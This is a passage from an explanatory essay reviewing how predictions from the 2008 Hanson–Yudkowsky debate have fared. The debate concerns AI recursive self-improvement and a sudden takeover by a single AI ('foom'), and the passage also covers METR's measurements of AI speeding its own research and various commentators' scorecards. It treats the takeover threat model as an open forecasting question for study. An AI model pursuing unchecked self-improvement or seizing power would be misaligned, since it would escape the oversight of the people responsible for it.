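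Patel's forecast does not require a runaway loop. He expects that within a year of a system like GPT-7 or GPT-8, AI research will make as much progress in one year as it did in the about six years between GPT-3 and GPT-6. A loop with a k of 0.83 would eventually produce that sixfold pace if outside inputs kept growing as before.

### Rising automation can look like rising returns

Progress can accelerate for some time even if returns to research are falling. Suppose r is 0.8. As AI takes over more of the work, k rises from near zero towards 0.8, and progress can become up to five times as fast before it levels off. Once AI does all the research and computing power stops growing, progress slows. If r is 1.2, k passes through the same values on its way above 1.

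The doubling that METR measured is good evidence that AI has begun to speed up its own development, and it makes a very weak feedback loop less likely. But it is consistent with r above or below 1. Several more years of faster progress might not settle the question either, if AI was still taking over new tasks throughout. AI would be doing nearly all the research by the time the data could distinguish the two cases.

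Better records could help distinguish between them sooner. Chan and colleagues want governments to consider requiring AI companies to report how they divide research spending among people, computing power for experiments, and computing power for AI that does research. Combined with yearly figures for software efficiency, this breakdown would show how much extra research each gain took. Anthropic publishes the share of code that AI writes and the share of work that it completes, but not this breakdown.

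## How the 2008 predictions have been scored

Nobody has yet shown whether returns on cognitive reinvestment rise or fall, so people who try to judge the debate have mostly scored other claims that Hanson and Yudkowsky made. The most thorough attempt is *Yudkowsky vs Hanson on FOOM*, a 2023 LessWrong essay. To avoid cherry-picking quotations, its author used only the ebook of the debate and looked for claims on which strong evidence had arrived since 2008. The author mostly kept to claims repeated in the book, and thought the essay was more likely to have missed an important statement than to have misjudged one.

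The test was whether later events would have been more surprising to someone who believed Yudkowsky or to someone who believed Hanson. Each claim in the table is worded so that Yudkowsky is the one who agrees with it.

| Claim | The essay's call |
|---|---|
| Cyc is not a promising route to AI | Yudkowsky |
| AI will come before brain emulations | Yudkowsky, by a little |
| AIs will not easily exchange what they have learned | Hanson |
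| Improvements to one AI project will seldom help another | Hanson |
| Algorithms matter much more than computing power | Hanson |
| Human knowledge matters little beside the right architecture | Unclear |
| Simple architectures will work across many fields | None, because Yudkowsky probably did not say it |

The prediction about computing power matters most. Yudkowsky had guessed that a mind about as smart as a human could run on a desktop computer from 2008, or maybe from 1996. But the deep learning boom began in 2012 with AlexNet, an image-recognition program with a far bigger network than its developers could have trained without graphics chips. The computing power developers used for training then doubled about every six months until 2020, and most of the gains in performance depended on this increase.

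Overall, the essay finds that Hanson did a little better, though its author could see a case for anything from a draw to a clear win for him. It also credits his method of using ordinary economics to predict that AI designs would converge and that advances would spread between projects. Yudkowsky's view of computing power, which he based on human evolution and brain size, mostly failed.

### Objections to the scorecard

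Two commenters would have scored the claim about exchanging knowledge in Yudkowsky's favor. One said that a language model can train on another model's output but cannot use that model's internal representations. The other said that developers mostly train each system from scratch, as Yudkowsky's view would suggest. Other commenters cited experiments in which researchers combined two models by averaging their weights, but this generally works only if the models shared the start of their training.

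The two sides considered different kinds of sharing. Companies easily share designs, tools and finished models, as Hanson expected of an industry with common standards. It is still hard to transfer a concept directly between two separately trained models, the problem Yudkowsky illustrated with his example of two AIs that had each learned about apples.

Another commenter thought the essay was too kind to Hanson, whose view seemed to imply that deep learning could not work at all. On this reading, Hanson admired Cyc because he expected intelligence to need much separate engineering for different skills.

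The judgment on computing power also drew objections. One commenter thought that sending the paper that introduced the transformer back to 2008 would have helped more than sending modern chips. Another noted that a laptop can run a language model, even though training one takes enormous computing power. The reply was that models small enough for a laptop were much worse than the best ones and could not go on learning, so they did not support the claim about a 2008 desktop. The thought experiment is harder to judge because Gundlach and colleagues later found that the transformer's advantage grows with computing power, which means there is no fixed way to divide the credit between the transformer and computing power.

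### Yudkowsky's case for himself

Yudkowsky thinks his side of the debate has fared better than Hanson's. In a later discussion with Richard Ngo, which the 2023 essay quotes, he said Hanson had expected AI to need separate training in many fields, and that on this view something like GPT-3 should not have existed. Yudkowsky recalled arguing that people can design cars although their brains have no "Car Design Cortex". He said GPT-3 turned out to be simpler and more general than even he had argued, so reality was further from Hanson's position than Yudkowsky's own position had been.

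The essay reports that searching the ebook for "car", "automobile" and "cortex" did not turn up this argument. Yudkowsky did say there that an AI able to replace a human in biology research could learn many other jobs, but that is a claim about the system's range, not its simplicity.

Better evidence for his case comes from Hanson's own words. Jotto999 (2022), in *Beware boasting about non-existent forecasting track records*, complained that Yudkowsky implied a good record without publishing forecasts that anyone could score. In the comments, Zack Davis quoted Hanson as calling it "pure fantasy" that feeding raw data into the right mathematical architecture could create human-level intelligence. Hanson's claim is specific enough to check, and language models have made it look very wrong, but the 2023 essay does not score it.

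Yudkowsky's reply to Jotto999 shows how hard it is to score a remark after the fact. In April 2022, users of the forecasting site Metaculus had moved their date for an early form of general AI about five years closer. Yudkowsky, who had not changed his mind, asked in public what the forecast would look like in three more years. Within a month, the date moved about another five years closer, and he counted this as a successful prediction. One reader objected that if the date had not moved, Yudkowsky could have said he was only asking a question. Another thought most forecasters would have expected a five-year drop at some point in three years. Later that year, Metaculus forecasts for general AI moved the other way, from 2036 in July to 2043 in September.

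Christiano scored the debate in the same comments and preferred Yudkowsky's position overall. He thought Yudkowsky had been right to expect faster progress in AI than Hanson did, and right that general methods would beat separate engineering for each field. But he thought Yudkowsky had done badly on who would build powerful AI. Yudkowsky had imagined a small group taking off in a basement, while real projects already cost billions of dollars. Another commenter answered that OpenAI had only about 30 people when it released GPT-2 and perhaps 60 when it released GPT-3. Ten months later, Davis reported that GPT-4's contributor list had 290 names, and the commenter accepted this as evidence against his view.

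### Garfinkel's criticism

In *On Deference and Yudkowsky's AI Risk Estimates* (2022), Ben Garfinkel was concerned more with how far people should trust Yudkowsky's estimates of the danger from AI than with who had won the debate. He had the impression that a dramatic and seemingly overconfident belief about technology had guided Yudkowsky's work at each stage of his career. One example was Yudkowsky's confidence that AI progress would be very sudden, happen in one place, and need little computing power.

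One respondent defended that belief as roughly correct and said Hanson deserved to lose many more points. The respondent first cited Christiano in support, then corrected this because Christiano thought Hanson had done better on sudden progress and on competition between projects. Garfinkel conceded that Hanson's praise for Cyc and his faith in many separate modules looked bad, and did not want to defend Hanson's overall performance.

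Garfinkel chose negative examples because he thought newcomers already knew about Yudkowsky's successes. His list is a reason not to take Yudkowsky's confidence on trust, but it cannot show how often Yudkowsky was right or whether Hanson was right more often.

It also led to an argument about double standards, because Jotto999 had refused to count Yudkowsky's loosely worded successes as a track record but then shared Garfinkel's list of equally loose failures. Jotto999 answered that when people without scored forecasts suggest they have predicted well, it is fair to point out their apparent mistakes. That is a reasonable reply to a boast, but comparing Yudkowsky with Hanson requires holding both to the same standard, and a strict standard would leave almost nothing to compare.

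### What Hanson changed and what he kept

Hanson has changed his views less. In AI Impacts' *Conversation with Robin Hanson* (2019), he said that human-level AI was probably at least a century away and that people overestimated the chance of foom. He based his timeline partly on asking experienced researchers how far their own fields had come. One of them, Melanie Mitchell, who studies analogies, had estimated that twenty years of progress had covered 5% of the distance to human-level analogical reasoning. Christiano tested this in 2022 by giving an OpenAI model ten puzzles of the kind she used, and it got nine right. The test was small and covered one narrow skill, but the result is hard to reconcile with the field needing centuries more.

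In *Foom Update* (May 2022), Hanson accepted that recent systems with simple designs performed impressively on a wide range of tasks, and that this suggested "a substantial influence of architecture", though perhaps no larger than in earlier AI. But he saw nothing in these systems to make foom more likely, because they had done basically no self-improvement and the best was not far ahead of the second and third best.

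His remark about self-improvement was fair in 2022 but is now out of date. AI writes most of Anthropic's code, and METR thinks it has helped speed up the company's progress. The observation that the gap between the leading systems is narrow has held up better.

Hanson's milder growth forecast, which *Contra Hanson on AI Risk* quotes, comes from a March 2023 post in which he also moved the transition from the next century to "the next few centuries". Further passages in *I don't get it, seriously I do not understand* show that his view of foom had not changed. He thought a transition of about ten years would give developers plenty of time to notice problems through ordinary testing, and he called chatbots especially unlike the self-improving agents people feared. One reader objected that three past transitions are far too few to predict the length of a fourth. Hanson was blogging mostly about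 culture and morality in September and October 2026.

### Emulations before AI

Hanson's forecast about emulations is one of the clearest in the debate, but it is still hard to score. In 2008, he thought brain emulations were slightly more likely than hand-coded AI to arrive first. Yudkowsky expected AI first, but said nobody knew even the decade it would arrive. In 2022, Christiano wrote that the question was still open but "the writing is on the wall". In the same month, Hanson wrote that recent systems were little evidence of which would come first. The 2023 essay scored the forecast in Yudkowsky's favor because AI had come a long way and emulations seemed as distant as ever.

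The forecast should count for only a little, because Hanson was close to neutral. Suppose "slightly more likely" meant 55%, leaving a 45% chance that AI would come first, and Yudkowsky put that chance at 80%. If AI does come first, someone who had trusted the two equally should then trust Yudkowsky about 1.8 times as much as Hanson. Even if Yudkowsky had been certain, the ratio would be only 2.2, about the same as for his bet with Christiano on the mathematical olympiad.

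Hanson believed human-level AI was centuries away. If so, one decade of good progress tells us little about whether it will arrive before brain emulations, and he was right to discount the new systems. If human-level AI is close, emulations have little chance of arriving first. His forecasts about timing and emulations therefore tend to succeed or fail together, and a scorer who penalizes him separately for each is partly counting one mistake twice.

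Hanson can be wrong on this point and keep most of his economic argument, since any cheap substitute for human workers would speed up growth in much the same way. The error matters more for the question of returns on cognitive reinvestment. Engineers could copy an emulated brain or run it faster without understanding it, but they would struggle to improve its design. AI researchers can change the design of their systems, which leaves more room for the kind of reinvestment Yudkowsky had in mind.

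### Why the scorers disagree

Many of the disputed claims were conditional. Yudkowsky wrote that if an AI takeoff happened in a world like that of 2008, where every project had an incompatible design, improvements would stay with the project that made them. Designs have since converged, so this claim was never tested, though he did lose his reason for expecting gains to stay local. His scenario of a small group in a basement is also hard to score. Christiano counts today's huge projects against Yudkowsky, but a defender can say that no team, small or large, has built a superintelligence yet.

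Yudkowsky has also said that his strong prediction concerns AIs well above the level of John von Neumann, and that he is less sure what happens below that level. Patel (2026), in *AI researchers debate what we should do next*, reports that Ege Erdil puts the chance of an intelligence explosion before 2029 that produces AIs better than any human expert at about 20%, while Daniel Kokotajlo puts it above 50%. Such an explosion would test the 2008 claim, but it has not happened.

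The absence of a foom since 2008 is only weak evidence for Hanson. He put the chance of a sudden takeover by a single AI below 1%, and thought Yudkowsky put it above 10%. If their estimates had been exactly 1% and 10%, spread evenly over a century, eighteen years without a foom would shift the odds toward Hanson by a factor of only 1.02, while a foom would shift them toward Yudkowsky by a factor of ten.

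The result also depends on how a scorer divides up the claims. Of the five rated fairly easy to call in the 2023 essay, Hanson wins three and Yudkowsky wins two. But two of Hanson's wins are about sharing between AI projects, and the essay says that one mirrors the other. If they count as one claim, the score is tied at two each. Christiano gave more weight to how fast AI would progress and how general it would be, and preferred Yudkowsky.

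The surprise test leaves room for this kind of choice. A year before the essay, Davis had warned that explaining why events fit one's views is not much harder than defending the views themselves. One reader of the essay added that a prediction people still argue over after the facts are in may have been closer to astrology than to forecasting. People's starting beliefs may also matter. Asterisk's *Why can’t technologists and economists agree on AI?* (2026) suggests that these beliefs, more than beliefs about AI, may keep technologists and economists from agreeing even when they have an incentive to find common ground.

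All these verdicts predate METR's 2026 measurements at Anthropic. They also leave out the debate's central question, because none of the seven claims in the 2023 essay is about whether one improvement makes the next easier or harder to find.
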